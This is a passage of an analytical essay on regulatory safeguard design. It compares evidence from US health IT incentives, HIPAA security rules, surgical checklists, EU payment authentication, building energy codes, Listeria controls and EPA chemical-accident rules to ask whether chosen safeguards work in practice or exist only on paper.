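### Does the easy item fit, or is it only cheap?

Organisations may choose a popular item because it suits them, not because it is easy. A rural district with a single high school can't close it, and may not find enough new teachers to replace half the staff. A pathologist who never meets patients has little reason to hand out educational material, so skipping that item isn't avoidance. In *EHR Incentive Programs*, a study of the first year's choices, Vincent, Kirk and Augustine (2012) found that 90% of specialists without patient contact skipped it, compared with 50% of all professionals. They warned that CMS needed to know why participants skipped an item before making it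 compulsory, because requiring an item they merely disliked would cause little trouble, but requiring one that didn't apply to them might keep them out of the programme.

Stage 2 came close to being the missing test, because it made many of the skipped items compulsory but still exempted participants to whom they didn't apply. If participants had skipped an item because it didn't apply to them, we would expect many to claim the exemption. The table compares the two stages, using CMS's figures.

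| Item | Skipped it when optional | Excused once compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders (professionals) | 79% | 2% |
| Online access for patients (professionals) | 71% | 1% |
| Reconciling medicines (professionals) | 48% | 7% |
| Summary of care (professionals) | 82% | 86% |
| Lab results to public health agencies (hospitals) | 82% | 13% |
| Data on symptoms (hospitals) | 76% | 22% |

For most of these items, lack of fit explains only a small part of the skipping. Nearly four in five professionals had passed over reminders, yet hardly any in Stage 2 qualified for an excuse. The summary of care is an exception, because so many professionals were excused from it that most who had skipped it probably referred or transferred few patients. Stage 2 excused anyone with fewer than 100 referrals or transfers in the reporting period, which is a generous limit, so some of them could have used the item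 a little. Hospitals had no such excuse. In Stage 1, 91% of them had left the summary of care off their list, but in Stage 2 they provided one for 78% of the patients they referred or transferred. The item was near the bottom of both lists, probably because it didn't fit most professionals' work and because most hospitals could avoid the effort.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only about a fifth of the professionals and two-fifths of the hospitals had reached Stage 2, and they were presumably the more capable ones. Participants who found the new requirements impossible may have dropped out and so be missing from the figures. More public health agencies could also accept data by then.

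Symptom data helps with the question of timing because it became compulsory for hospitals but stayed optional for professionals. The share of hospitals that sent this data, or at least tested sending it, rose from 21% to 78%. Among professionals it rose from 6% to 17%, and 69% still skipped the item, almost the same as before. If better-equipped agencies had been the main cause, the share among professionals should have risen more, unless the agencies were mostly interested in hospitals. Many hospitals also seem to have been able to send the data early on. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that 55% of participating hospitals could do so in 2012, though it measures this differently from CMS.

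Even a clean version of this test would show only that participants could do what they had skipped, not that it was worth doing. A doctor with a small practice may have judged, correctly, that phoning patients worked better than automatic reminders, but Stage 2 didn't allow an exemption for that reason. To find out whether an item was worthwhile, someone would have to compare patients' health at similar practices with and without it.

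Another test is whether choices follow needs. They did for patient education, which was skipped most by specialists who saw no patients. They did not for online access to records, where Vincent and colleagues found no notable difference between types of professional, although family doctors see the same patients for years and some specialists never meet theirs. Location mattered much more. In 2011 only 22% of professionals in Wisconsin skipped online access, compared with 65% nationally, and patients in Wisconsin can't have had that much more use for it. Vincent and colleagues suggest that the software vendors who dominate a state may influence which items its professionals choose, and an item that comes ready-made with the software takes almost no effort to select.

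That may also explain most of the cases where participants chose something demanding. Landscape features such as hedges made up as much as 48% of the focus areas in Schleswig-Holstein, according to ARC2020's *Ecological Focus Area in Germany*, but typically only 1% to 3% in the rest of the country. Schleswig-Holstein is known for its old hedge banks, so farmers there could presumably declare hedges that already existed. Hospitals were far more willing to send immunisation data than other public health data, and Vincent and colleagues point out that immunisation registries were already in wider use. The districts that replaced half a school's staff are the best counterexample, since turnaround was hard for everyone, though some of them may have chosen it only because of the department's cap on transformation.

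An item's difficulty depends on who is choosing, so a regulator who looks only at the list will misjudge it. Planting a hedge takes work, but a farmer who already has one can count it without doing anything. Letting him count it may still be fair, and may stop him from digging it up, but it adds no new habitat. To tell new measures from existing ones, a regulator needs a record of what each party had in place before the rule began. The European auditors could estimate the effect of greening because they compared the same farms in 2014 and 2015. CMS asked participants what share of patients they had reached, but its published figures have no such baseline.

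A change in the cost of an option can also help show why organisations chose it. The ban on pesticides made some nitrogen-fixing crops more expensive to grow as focus areas, but it didn't change what the wildlife on each farm needed. If many farmers then switched to fallow land, cost must have driven their earlier choice. If they kept the same crops and stopped spraying, the crops probably suited their farms. A more direct test would be to get an independent opinion on what each party should choose before it chooses. The Netherlands and Poland had such opinions for their national lists, so the auditors could tell that the two governments had put convenience ahead of wildlife. None of the three programmes collected them for individual farms, hospitals or schools.

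## Do required safeguards work, or do they exist only on paper?

A hospital that picks a demanding safeguard may still get little from it, because buying software or printing a form is much easier than changing how people work. Data security in American hospitals is a good place to study this gap between having a safeguard and using it, because federal law requires safeguards, an industry survey records which ones each hospital has, and many breaches become public.

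### Hospital data security

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published its Security Rule for electronic patient data in 2003, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must adopt every measure the rule labels "required". They must use their judgement about measures labelled "addressable".

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to change the rule, explains what the current rule requires for encryption, an "addressable" safeguard. A hospital must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances, given how much it would help protect the data. If it is, the hospital must encrypt. If not, the hospital must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable and appropriate.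 So "addressable" doesn't mean optional, but a hospital can lawfully end up with neither encryption nor a substitute.

This is a form of "comply or explain" that also requires a hospital to consider whether a safeguard suits it. French funds without a gate had to explain why to the regulator and in their prospectuses, whereas a hospital only keeps its explanation on file in case an investigator asks for it.

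*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 breaches. It measured security by counting how many of ten technologies a hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. Every item counted equally, much as it would under a menu rule. Hospitals with more of these technologies had somewhat more breaches, and the study's checks suggested that this wasn't because breaches had led hospitals to buy more security.

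Angst and colleagues suspected that the average combined two kinds of hospital. Substantive adopters build a technology into their daily work, while symbolic adopters have it mainly to look responsible. A database of installed software can't distinguish them, so the researchers used a statistical model that sorts hospitals into two groups by how their breaches developed over time. In one group, the link between having more technology and having more breaches got worse every year. In the other, the likelihood of a breach levelled off after 2006. Hospitals in the worsening group tended to be smaller, older and slower to adopt new technology. They were also more often for-profit or religious, and less often teaching hospitals. The researchers concluded that these were the symbolic adopters.

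That conclusion is plausible, but the model used breaches to identify the groups, so its results aren't independent evidence that symbolic adoption leads to breaches. Nobody checked whether staff at these hospitals used their security tools. The worsening group may also be very small. By 2013 its members' estimated chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than everyone else's, yet only 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If both figures are right, the group can't contain more than about 5% of hospitals. Angst and colleagues also counted a breach anywhere in a hospital chain as a breach at every member hospital, which gave them 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010. An earlier study using the same databases had found 234.

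The earlier study, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), compares voluntary and compelled safeguards more directly. According to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, the study covers 2,386 hospitals over five years. Kwon and Johnson separated security spending that came before any breach from spending that followed one, and estimated how each affected the rate of later failures. In the version of their analysis that uses estimated costs, each unit of spending before a breach was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower where no legal pressure applied, but only about 1% lower where it did. Spending after a breach made no measurable difference.

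Kwon and Johnson take this to mean that voluntary investments work better than compelled ones. A hospital that studies its own threats may well buy more useful things than one that is trying to satisfy a law. But in the same model, legal pressure is itself associated with a much lower failure rate, nearly 80% lower for a hospital with no counted spending. The law may have made hospitals do the most useful things first, so that anything extra added less. The study's main weakness is that hospitals weren't randomly assigned to spend early or late. Those that invest before anything goes wrong are probably better run in other ways, and a statistical correction can only partly account for that difference. The study gives some reason to value voluntary effort, but it is a poor argument for abolishing requirements.

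Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied one safeguard, encryption software, in 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, about 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicised loss of data. Hospitals with encryption software were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one, even after adjusting for size, finances and other computer systems.

Hospitals with more valuable data might be more likely both to buy encryption and to lose data. To account for this, Miller and Tucker used differences between state laws. Most states had begun to require organisations to tell people when their data was lost, and many waived this requirement if the data was encrypted. A waiver gives a hospital a reason to buy encryption that has little to do with how well it guards its data. Adoption rose from 38% to 52% in states that passed a law with a full waiver, and from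 50% to 54% in states whose law had no waiver. Among hospitals that bought encryption because of a waiver, encryption raised the chance of a publicised loss by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, almost four times the first estimate.

Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals that encrypt for legal advantage may do it less thoroughly, and that staff may take less care with equipment they believe is safe. In their example, a thief stole a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in 2006. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

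Miller and Tucker counted publicised losses, not misuse of the data, so their findings don't show that encryption harms patients. If nobody can read a lost laptop, the loss hurts the hospital more than its patients. The survey they used asked only whether a hospital had encryption, so a hospital that encrypted one server counted the same as one that encrypted everything. Hacking accounted for only 2% of the medical data losses in their records, so the result may not apply to today's ransomware attacks, in which criminals break in and lock or steal the data. The result does suggest that a legal incentive to own a safeguard can spread ownership quickly without making losses rarer.

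### The proposal to end "addressable" measures

In December 2024 HHS proposed to drop the distinction and make all the rule's measures compulsory, with limited exceptions. It argues that assessing encryption case by case no longer serves much purpose, because most software has encryption built in, affordable tools exist for the rest, and most hospitals should already have concluded that they must encrypt. HHS also cites the growing number of breaches and inconsistent compliance with the existing rule.

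The proposal would change how organisations check their safeguards as well as which ones they need. They would have to:

- scan their systems for vulnerabilities at least every six months
- hold a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year
- test whether certain security measures actually work, also once a year, in place of a general duty to maintain them
- audit their own compliance every year
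- have written procedures for restoring certain systems and data within 72 hours of losing them

The proposal would require contractors that handle patient data to get a written analysis from an expert each year verifying that their technical safeguards are in place. It would also create a lot of new paperwork, since every policy, procedure, plan and analysis under the rule would have to be in writing.

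HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA security rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. An association of hospital technology executives, together with more than 100 health systems and other providers, asked the department to withdraw the proposal. They objected to its cost and deadlines, which would generally give organisations 180 days to comply after the rule took effect.

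Part of the disagreement is about what the existing rule already requires. HHS says most obligations would change little. If HHS is right, much of the cost is for things hospitals should have done years ago, and the protests suggest that many have relied heavily on the flexibility of "addressable" safeguards. But the yearly tests and audits are new, and a small rural clinic can't spread their cost over many patients. The objection to the deadlines holds even if every measure is worthwhile, because people who have to install something in six months are more likely to do it badly.

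Software makers complain instead that the proposal is vague. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources* (2026) points out that it would require encryption in line with "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords in line with "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming any source. This wording lets the rule keep up with technology, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that HHS wanted to remove, because a hospital might not know whether its encryption was good enough.

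Encryption remains addressable for now because HHS has not published its final rule, which it had planned for May 2026. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the department moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The department's autumn 2026 agenda kept the July 2027 forecast, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI*.

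### One checklist, two results

The comparison is cleaner in surgery, because two large studies looked at much the same safeguard. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, known allergies and a count of the sponges.

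In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in a province that had required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly. They compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a three-month period afterwards.

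| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with a reduction in the odds of up to 20%, so the checklist may still prevent some deaths. But the results from Urbach and colleagues rule out a reduction close to the halving of deaths seen in the eight hospitals.

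The eight-hospital study may have overestimated the checklist's benefit, which may explain part of the gap. It had no comparison group, so anything else that improved during the year would look like an effect of the checklist. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. The benefit was larger in poorer countries, where more patients had been dying and there was more room for improvement than in Ontario. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

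The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. In the original study, a local leader introduced it in a few operating rooms at each site, after researchers had measured what the teams there were leaving out. The teams received training, and observers recorded what they did. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps. Patients got all six in 34% of operations before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so the checklist changed what teams did, but many patients still missed at least one step. The Ontario study had no observers, only the hospitals' own reports that they used the checklist in nearly every operation.

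Such reports can be badly wrong. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at one American hospital. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut in every operation, but the teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks and never all 13. A study of one hospital can't establish what happened in Ontario, but this one shows that a hospital can record full compliance when its teams do few of the checks.

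A voluntary programme in South Carolina had better results. Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, compared 14 hospitals that completed a long programme of training and support with 44 that didn't. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the first group and rose slightly in the second, from 3.50% to 3.71%. As evidence for voluntary adoption, this has the same problem as the hospital spending data, because hospitals that finish a demanding programme are likely to be improving in other ways too. It is also unclear whether the results differed from Ontario's mainly because the programme was voluntary or because it included training and support, which a government could also fund if it required a checklist.

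### Requiring a plan and leaving the measures free

If required safeguards can exist only on paper, a duty to produce a plan seems even worse, because a plan is itself a document. Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan instead of adopting particular measures, relies on what firms learn while writing the plan.

One example is a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Plants that use large amounts of listed chemicals must work out where they use them, examine ways to use less, and write a plan that a certified planner approves, but they do not have to carry it out. The hope is that managers who have studied the problem will find changes worth making, often because wasted chemicals cost money.

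Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this with data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing plants in the 14 states with planning laws of this type with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws came in. Plants under a planning law released roughly 30% less toxic material, measured by weight, than they otherwise would have. They also reported more changes that cut pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, after which Bennear could no longer detect a difference.

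This is some of the best evidence for free choice under a general duty, and the effect is large for a law that didn't require plants to change anything. But plants report their own releases, and they don't have to report if they use less than a certain amount of a chemical, so some apparent reductions may come from plants dropping below that threshold. A kilogram of a mild irritant also counts the same as a kilogram of a carcinogen. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that affect pollution, although comparing each plant with its own past controls for differences that stay constant.

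The reason the effect faded matters to anyone who wants to copy the approach. Plants may have made the cheap improvements in the first few rounds of planning, leaving little for the law to achieve after that. Managers may instead have started copying the previous year's plan with a new date, or plants in other states may have caught up. The first explanation would be a reason to end or change the duty after a few years, while the second would be a reason to check the plans more carefully.

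The result is also likely to depend on the type of harm. Using less of a chemical saves money, so a plant that finds a way to do it has a financial reason to go ahead. Most security measures only cost money until something goes wrong, so a hospital may analyze its weaknesses thoroughly and still do nothing about them. The existing HIPAA rule already requires a thorough risk analysis, yet HHS complains of uneven compliance.

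### What turns a measure into a working control

These cases differ too much for a clear ranking of causes, and no study varied one factor while holding the others constant. But the measures that seem to have worked took a lot of people's time. The eight hospitals trained their surgical teams, the South Carolina programme lasted years, and Massachusetts plants had to study their own production. The pattern looks similar among listed companies. *Where is IT in Information Security?* covers 260 American firms over eight years, and its results suggest that security measures may not prevent breaches unless awareness of threats and countermeasures also rises.

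Staff time is easy for a regulator to record but hard to judge. An hour-long training video counts as an hour of training even if everyone does something else while it plays. Testing checks the result instead. A hospital that restores its patient records from a backup within 72 hours has shown that the backup works, which a description of the system can't do. A penetration test similarly shows whether the firewall, the passwords and the staff who watch for intruders work together, which counting them does not. HHS's yearly tests are a good idea, although there is no direct evidence yet on how much they would reduce breaches, and a hospital could pay testers to be lenient.

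A measure can also work as designed but protect against the wrong threat. Encryption makes a stolen laptop harder to read, but it doesn't stop an employee who has the password from selling patient records. Fraud made up about a fifth of the medical data losses that Miller and Tucker studied. The "addressable" category at least makes hospitals assess whether a measure suits their circumstances, but they make that assessment themselves, and usually nobody reads it until after a breach. Little of value would be lost if a rule made encryption compulsory and still let hospitals assess whether other measures suit them, as long as someone reviewed those assessments.

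Inspectors can find out whether people use a safeguard, but only by checking what people do. The children's hospital with perfect records would pass any review of its paperwork but fail if an inspector spent a morning in the operating room. Angst and colleagues cite research on total quality management, another management practice, which found that hospitals facing active inspection were more likely to adopt it in practice rather than only on paper. People behave better when they know someone is watching, but unannounced visits and automatic logs reduce this bias. Such inspection costs much more than counting documents, so a regulator would have to concentrate it on the safeguard choices that look least convincing.

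### The case for starting on paper

Adopting a safeguard only on paper is arguably still worthwhile, because it makes later use possible. A French fund can't use a redemption gate that isn't in its documents, and it's too late to add one during a run. A hospital can't encrypt a laptop that has already gone missing. If the first step is cheap and the need for it comes without warning, it makes sense to require it of everyone, even if most won't use it for a while.

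Using safeguards well also takes time. In the healthier group of hospitals that Angst and colleagues identified, the likelihood of a breach took at least a year to level off. A three-month comparison like the one in Ontario could miss such a slow improvement, and someone who judged a new requirement by its first results might give up on it too early.

Compliance for its own sake also seems to help the organisations that need it most. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to study how compliance and actual security affected each other. Compliance significantly improved security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in mature ones, presumably because they were already doing more than the rules required. The study relied on hospitals' own beliefs about how well they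 complied, which is a weak measure, and 243 hospitals is not many once they are split into groups. But the pattern makes sense, because a weak organisation learns from the list what a competent one would do.

This evidence supports safeguards that exist only on paper as a first step, but not as a permanent state. Many American hospitals, for example, could send symptom data early on, but left this reporting off their list of chosen items until it became compulsory. Already having the software probably made the change much faster, but hospitals changed only after a second requirement, that they use it.

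A safeguard on paper can also weaken real protection. The hospitals Miller and Tucker studied may have grown careless because they had encryption, and a health ministry that sees 99% compliance with a checklist has little reason to pay for more training. The risk is greatest where real tests of a safeguard are rare. Surgical teams operate every day, so a hospital can find out within months whether its checklist works. A fund that has never closed its gate, or a hospital that has never restored data from its backups, could believe in a paper safeguard for ten years.

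## How can a regulator steer the choice without dictating it?

Several designs fall between requiring a certain number of safeguards and ordering firms to adopt particular ones. A regulator can sort the list into categories and require safeguards from more than one, give more credit for stronger safeguards, inspect firms more closely when they choose weaker ones, or name a preferred safeguard and accept a substitute that protects as well.

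### Categories: proving who is paying

When someone in the EU pays online, the bank usually has to check the payer's identity in at least two ways. EU law sorts the permitted checks into knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The two checks must come from different categories and be independent, so that a thief who breaks one doesn't also break the other. This "strong customer authentication" has been compulsory since 2020, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025). Banks must therefore combine different types of check, whereas ESMA only asked fund managers to consider choosing tools of different types.

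Requiring safeguards from different categories works very well against one threat, the fake banking website. A criminal who runs one can collect thousands of passwords, and would collect a second password just as easily, but can't collect thousands of phones. The requirement therefore reduces the share of failures that have a common cause. It also means the regulator doesn't have to decide whether a fingerprint is better than a password, only whether the same attack is likely to capture both.

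The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank reported in December 2025 that fraud accounted for about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, and that the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion (EBA, 2025). They concluded that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, especially on cards.

The overall rate is a poor guide to card fraud, because €4.2 billion at 0.002% implies roughly €200 trillion of payments, most of it in large bank transfers. In the previous joint report, fraud made up 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023 but only 0.001% of the value of credit transfers, according to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*. Authenticated payments had less fraud than unauthenticated ones, most clearly on cards. In the newer report,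 card fraud was 17 times as high for some cross-border payments, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Part of that gap probably comes from payments where the bank at the other end is outside the EU and doesn't have to ask for two elements.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of authentication. Banks may skip it for some low-risk payments, such as small ones, so unauthenticated payments within Europe should be safer to begin with. If they still have more fraud, authentication probably helps more than the raw comparison suggests. The cross-border figure probably overstates the effect, since criminals presumably go where the checks are weakest. They may do so inside Europe too, since A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests that they exploit the exemptions.

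Criminals also get round both elements at once by tricking the payer. A caller pretends to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to send money to a "safe" account. The customer then authenticates the payment with their own password and fingerprint. Every category on the EU's list tests who is paying, so a third element wouldn't help when the real customer is making the payment. Fraud by credit transfer rose 24% in 2024, A&O Shearman reports, compared with 4% for cards. (The firm gives the total for transfers as €2.5 billion in one summary and €2.2 billion in the other.) Silent Eight's *The Joint EBA-ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report* notes that some authenticated payments had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. Tricked payers could explain this, but so could banks that reserve authentication for payments that look risky.

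The EU's new Payment Services Regulation loosens the category requirement. The Council of the EU published the final compromise text on 23 April 2026 (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, 2026), and Clifford Chance expected formal adoption that spring (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). The general requirement stays, but according to IDnow, an identity-checking company, a bank may now use two inherence elements together, such as a face and a voice. This may help people who struggle with passwords or don't own a smartphone. It also brings back a common cause of failure, because a forger could use one good video of a person to fake both.

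Other parts of the regulation, outside the list of elements, deal with tricked payers. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* says banks will have to block suspicious payments in some circumstances and make customers wait before a higher spending limit takes effect. Dutch banks already impose a four-hour wait. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that a provider without robust fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses in full. This liability could matter more than any change to the categories, because a bank that pays for fraud has a reason to look for safeguards that aren't on any list.

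### Weights: credits for energy efficiency

Grouping safeguards into categories treats every item in a group as equally good. When items differ a lot in strength, a regulator can instead score each one and require a minimum total. US building codes switched to scoring for energy efficiency.

The International Energy Conservation Code is a model code that states and cities adopt, often with amendments. Section C406 of the 2018 edition required a new commercial building to have one extra efficiency feature from a list of eight. Builders could choose any of them, so they had good reason to pick the cheapest. The 2021 edition instead requires ten credits, and the number each feature earns depends on the type of building and the climate.

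The example below uses a small office building. Its costs and credits are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, but as in the code, efficient cooling earns more credits in a hot place and insulation earns more in a cold one.

| Feature | Cost | Credits in a hot climate | Credits in a cold climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lighting controls | $10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-power lighting | $20,000 | 8 | 6 |
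| Tighter air sealing | $25,000 | 2 | 9 |
| More efficient cooling | $40,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Better insulation | $90,000 | 3 | 10 |

If the builder had to choose just one feature, they would buy the lighting controls in either climate, for $10,000 and two credits' worth of savings. With a target of ten credits, the cheapest choice in the hot climate is low-power lighting plus the controls, for $30,000. In the cold climate that pair earns only eight credits, so the builder buys air sealing and the controls, for $35,000. The builder still picks the cheapest way to comply, but it now saves about as much energy as the code's writers wanted. One strong feature can also be enough, as insulation is in the cold climate, whereas California's pool law never accepts a fence alone.

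The weights have to be roughly right, and they go out of date. Suppose ordinary lights improve until they all count as low-power. The builder in the hot climate then gets eight credits for lights they would have bought anyway, much as Polish farmers got credit for features that were already on their land. The code's writers can correct this when they publish a new edition every three years, though a state may keep using an old edition for years.

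Adding up credits can also overstate the total savings. Efficient lights give off less heat, so the building needs less cooling and efficient cooling equipment saves less energy. Credit values are also predictions based on simulated buildings. If a tenant disables the lighting controls, the building keeps its credits but uses more electricity.

Weights are easy to set for energy because every feature on the list saves energy, and a meter can measure how much. A regulator setting weights for pool safeguards would have to decide how many door latches protect as well as a fence, with far less evidence.

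### Scrutiny: testing the plants that choose weaker controls

Cooking kills *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, but a cooked ham can pick it up again from a slicer or a conveyor belt. Since October 2003, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, has required American plants that make ready-to-eat meat and poultry to choose one of three ways to control the bacterium.

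The strongest option combines a treatment that kills bacteria after the product has been exposed, such as steam or high pressure, with an ingredient or process that stops surviving bacteria from growing. The middle option uses one of the two along with sanitation, and the weakest relies on sanitation alone. Some evidence supports this order, since an FSIS risk assessment done before the rule found that combining measures lowered the risk of illness or death the most.

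Plants may choose any of the three, but the choice affects how much they must test surfaces that touch food. The frequencies in the table come from FSIS (2021), a training handout for inspectors.

| What the plant uses | Surface testing |
|---|---|
| A killing treatment and a growth inhibitor (Alternative 1) | Voluntary, with at least two samples a year from each line recommended |
| A killing treatment and sanitation (Alternative 2, choice 1) | Voluntary, with at least four a year recommended |
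| A growth inhibitor and sanitation (Alternative 2, choice 2) | Compulsory |
| Sanitation alone (Alternative 3) | Compulsory |

Plants with weaker controls can also expect FSIS to test them more often. Testing costs money, and a bad result costs much more because the plant can't sell food that has touched a contaminated surface. Another training text explains that this food legally counts as adulterated (FSIS, 2021).

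Extra inspections for firms that choose weaker options can discourage those options without banning them. The four-safeguard example shows why this can be better than a category requirement. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm prefers the cheap, weak pair C and D to the stronger pair B and C by only 1.88. If extra inspections cost any firm relying on C and D another 2, an ordinary firm switches to B and C, as it would under a category requirement. But a firm where only C and D work can keep them and accept the extra inspections, for a social cost of 17.6 plus the inspectors' time, compared with 21 if it had to add B.

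The inspections have to cost a firm between 1.88 and 3.48, though. Below that range, no firm switches. Above it, even the firm with no use for B buys it to avoid the inspections.

Many small and medium-sized meat plants didn't move to the strongest option. According to Food Quality & Safety, a trade magazine, they struggled with it because of their building design and a lack of resources, even when their products suited it. The scheme may have worked as intended, with more testing at plants that couldn't easily add a treatment. Or the extra testing may have cost too little to persuade plants to switch. To tell which, we would need to know what each plant would have paid for a treatment and what the extra tests cost it.

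Federal testing found *Listeria* in a falling share of ready-to-eat meat over the 1990s and 2000s, but the fall began well before the rule. FSIS introduced the rule after a series of outbreaks and recalls, as its *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2015) recounts, and these gave companies a reason to improve sanitation even without a regulation. FSIS also changed how it picked plants and products to sample, so the yearly figures aren't fully comparable. The trend is therefore weak evidence for the rule as a whole, and almost no evidence on whether linking tests to the choice of controls helped. A better test would follow plants that switched options and compare them with similar plants that didn't.

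A plant that takes its own samples has an incentive not to find contamination. It can swab straight after cleaning, or swab the flat steel and leave out the crevices. It also gains a lot by claiming to use a killing treatment, because that moves it from compulsory to voluntary testing. Inspectors therefore have to check that the treatment works. Even at an honest plant that takes the recommended two samples a year, the treatment could fail the day after one sample and six months could pass before the next.

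### Equivalence: is an alarm as good as a wall?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule in March 2024 that ranks safeguards against chemical accidents. Inherently safer designs rank highest because they reduce the hazard itself, for example by replacing a toxic chemical. Passive measures, such as dikes and blast walls, come next and work without power or human action. Active measures, such as alarms and automatic shutdown systems, need power or moving parts. Procedural measures, such as a limit on how full a tank may be, depend on people.

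The central requirement applies to 662 refineries and chemical plants that are within a mile of another such site, use hydrogen fluoride to make petrol components, or have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. Each must adopt either at least one passive measure or safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk at least as much as a passive measure would.

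The regulation's text, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *68.67 Process hazard analysis* (2024), contains no method, unit or threshold for showing this when comparing an alarm with a dike. Suppose a dike would contain 90% of spills. The plant proposes a leak detector that works 95% of the time and an operator who closes the right valve in 90% of cases. Both have to succeed, so the combination contains 85.5% of spills and fails the test. But if the plant's engineers assume 98% and 93%, it contains 91.1% and passes. The operator's figure is largely a matter of judgement, and the engineers who choose it work for the company that would have to build the dike if the combination failed the test.

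A plant that adopts no safer design can also comply with just one active measure if it shows that no passive measure is practicable, or with one procedural measure if no active one is practicable either. It doesn't have to show that this measure is as good as a passive one such as a dike. But it must document, to the regulator's satisfaction, why it rejected the better measures, and it can't rely on cost or lost profit alone. This standard is tougher than the one hospitals face for encryption.

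Each plant also chooses from measures that its own team identified, so a team that identifies fewer expensive options has fewer rejections to justify. One measure per site is not much for a refinery, which could presumably comply by building a dike around a minor tank. Some commenters wanted plants to adopt every practicable measure, but the agency thought this too burdensome, as it explained in EPA (2024), its reply to an industry petition.

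The EPA's case for requiring anything at all was close to the delegation theory. As the safety consultancy Primatech summarises it, neighbours bear much of the cost of an accident and firms find rare disasters hard to assess, so it may be unreasonable to leave the final decision to the plant. In the final rule, EPA (2024), the agency also calculated that the sites it had singled out (about 5% of regulated sites, together with other refineries and chemical plants that had had recent accidents) accounted for 42% of accidents and 83% of the damage from 2016 to 2020. This evidence is partly circular, since having an accident was one way a site could enter the group.

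The two sides disagreed most about hydrogen fluoride. In an accident at a Philadelphia refinery, explosions threw a 19-ton piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River, and about 3,300 pounds of the chemical escaped into the air. The refinery's worst-case estimate was a release reaching more than seven miles, in an area with over a million people. Safety campaigners wanted the EPA to ban the chemical at refineries because some refineries already use substitutes. Industry commenters replied that no refinery release had ever caused life-threatening injuries in the surrounding community, and they credited the industry's own safety standard. The EPA left the decision to each plant. It reasoned that what is practicable depends on the site. Replacing or modifying a unit can cost from $50 million to $900 million.

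Trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, petitioned the EPA to reconsider in May 2024. They argued that the agency lacked the authority to order plants to adopt safer designs, that its ranking of measures was unclear and that it had never put the details out for comment. The EPA refused in December. It conceded that it had not published the exact method in advance, but said everyone knew a requirement was possible.

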